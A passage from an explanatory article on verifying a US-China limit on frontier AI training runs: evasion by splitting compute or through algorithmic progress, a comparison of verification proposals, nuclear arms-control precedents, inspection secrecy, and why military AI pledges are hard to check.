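A developer could split the 32,000 chips among 32 sites of 1,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 megawatts. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could find sites of that size. The sites would have to keep exchanging updates to the model, which slows training, but Baker and colleagues report growing success with this approach. Tracking chips from the factory would help inspectors find such sites. More sites would also need more staff, any of whom might reveal them.

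Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year. If that continues, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today by training for 90 days on about 11,000 chips next year, 3,600 the year after and 1,200 in three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

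The two governments could lower the threshold each year, which would bring in more companies and smaller sites, or they could restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes ways to check such restrictions, including software that scans all of users' exchanges with an AI system for signs of banned research. Even with this much surveillance, research could continue in small, secret data centres, according to the paper.

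Baker and colleagues think such checks probably can't hold back a given capability forever, so they would use the checks to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. The MIRI researchers want research restrictions because they doubt defences would be enough.

Developers can also undermine the limit by continuing to train a model after its first round of training, for example by having it practise problems and rewarding good answers. If the limit counted each round separately, a developer could do a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and follow it with another of the same size. Counting all rounds together would solve this in principle, but inspectors would have to know the model's whole training history. Some models also do better when they use more computing on each answer, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

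### Which methods are ready

Draft treaties for AI date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* drew on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. More recent proposals give more detail on how a limit would work in practice. The newest, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), came out on 24 November and has American and Chinese co-authors.

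| Proposal | Limit | Inspections | Still missing | Authors' view of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | None of its own; methods for any rule on AI that uses thousands of chips for months | Checks on random samples of chips, and interviews with staff | Secure chips, interception devices and sensors | Staff-based checks could start soon; a cheat could get around the technical ones until research advances |
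| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22; further training of existing models capped at 10^23 | US and Chinese inspectors on site, who must approve runs in writing; challenge inspections | Tamper-resistant controls on chips, two to five years away | Technically sufficient if adopted now, but the political will is lacking |
| *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* | Existing controls on chip exports | Visits, or video tours directed by an auditor | Wide use of location checks by response time | Visits are established; response timing is new |
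| Shih and colleagues | None; discusses how to turn goals into claims that someone can check | Oversight, combined with technical proofs and infrastructure | Methods that both countries trust | Varies by method; more research and testing needed |

MIRI can describe its draft as ready now because the draft relies on inspectors in data centres until better chips exist. The draft's estimate that those chips would take two to five years comes from a 2024 report, and Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress in the following year. The paper by Baker and colleagues has not been through formal peer review.

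Little money has gone into closing the gap. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Even at the top of that range, the two years' total would buy fewer than 500 H100 chips. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's blog post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

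### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Rivals can open their most sensitive sites to each other's inspectors if they want an agreement enough, as Washington and Moscow did while they still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. Under the START treaty of 1991, they exchanged site diagrams and coordinates for their strategic weapons and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side keep inspectors for 13 years at the gates of a missile factory, where they could x-ray some of the vehicles that left.

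The most useful precedent may be the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, but their estimates were too high because the rock at the Soviet site carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site with its own instruments, and the treaty took effect two years later. The United States and China could likewise measure an AI training run of known size in each country to find out how accurate their methods are before relying on them.

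Other parts of the nuclear experience do not carry over to AI. The computing needed for a given AI model keeps falling, while the plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. A secret training run also leaves no trace as detectable as plutonium's radiation. Unlike missiles, which belong to governments, millions of AI chips belong to companies that use them every day for legitimate work. Cutting up a missile destroys it for good, but someone can keep a copy of a banned model on a few disks.

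An AI agreement would also give much less warning if a country quit. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A country with a million registered H100s could in theory perform 10^26 operations in three days. Coordinating that many chips would slow the run, but the other side might still have only weeks to respond.

### Inspections and secrets

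Companies and intelligence agencies will object that inspectors could steal what they inspect. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and they fit on portable disks. The United States has more to lose from theft than China while it leads in AI, and Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan.

The risk depends on what inspectors need to see. To enforce the notice rule, they mainly need to know how much computing took place. The MIRI draft would require much more, including supervised access to all code and data for larger runs, though it forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the building. The locations of data centres are less sensitive, since the largest are hard to hide.

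For tests that involve the model itself, Baker and colleagues describe a secure computing site guarded by both sides. The inspectors provide and guard the computers, so the developer can't rig the test. The developer controls what leaves the site and lets out only the agreed result, which may be just "pass" or "fail". A thousand pass-or-fail results contain only a thousand bits of information, so nobody could use them to steal a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up eight trillion bits when each parameter is stored at eight bits.

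An idea is harder to protect, because the trick behind a better training method might fit in a paragraph that an inspector could memorise. Automated tests would reduce that risk, but whoever writes them has to anticipate every form of cheating.

Some chips can also run a test on encrypted data without showing either side the other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The participants were on good terms, so the pilot is weak evidence of how well the method would withstand a hostile state. For now, secrecy is a strong reason to stop a rival from examining models, but not from counting chips.

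### Why military pledges are harder to check

Inspectors have far less to look for when they check a promise about how armies use AI. A large training run occupies a data centre for months, but a drone's targeting software can run on one small computer. A software setting may determine whether the drone waits for an officer's approval before firing, and a technician can change that setting in minutes. An inspection would therefore show only how the drone was set at the time.

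After a strike, the best evidence of whether a person approved it would be in military records that neither army would show the other. According to TechRadar, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on human control reached in Shenzhen.

Checks on large-scale computing would not fill this gap. Baker and colleagues note that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. The checks could cover a large model trained specially for war, but only if both armies opened their data centres to inspectors. If a limit exempted military data centres, either government could move a forbidden training run into one.
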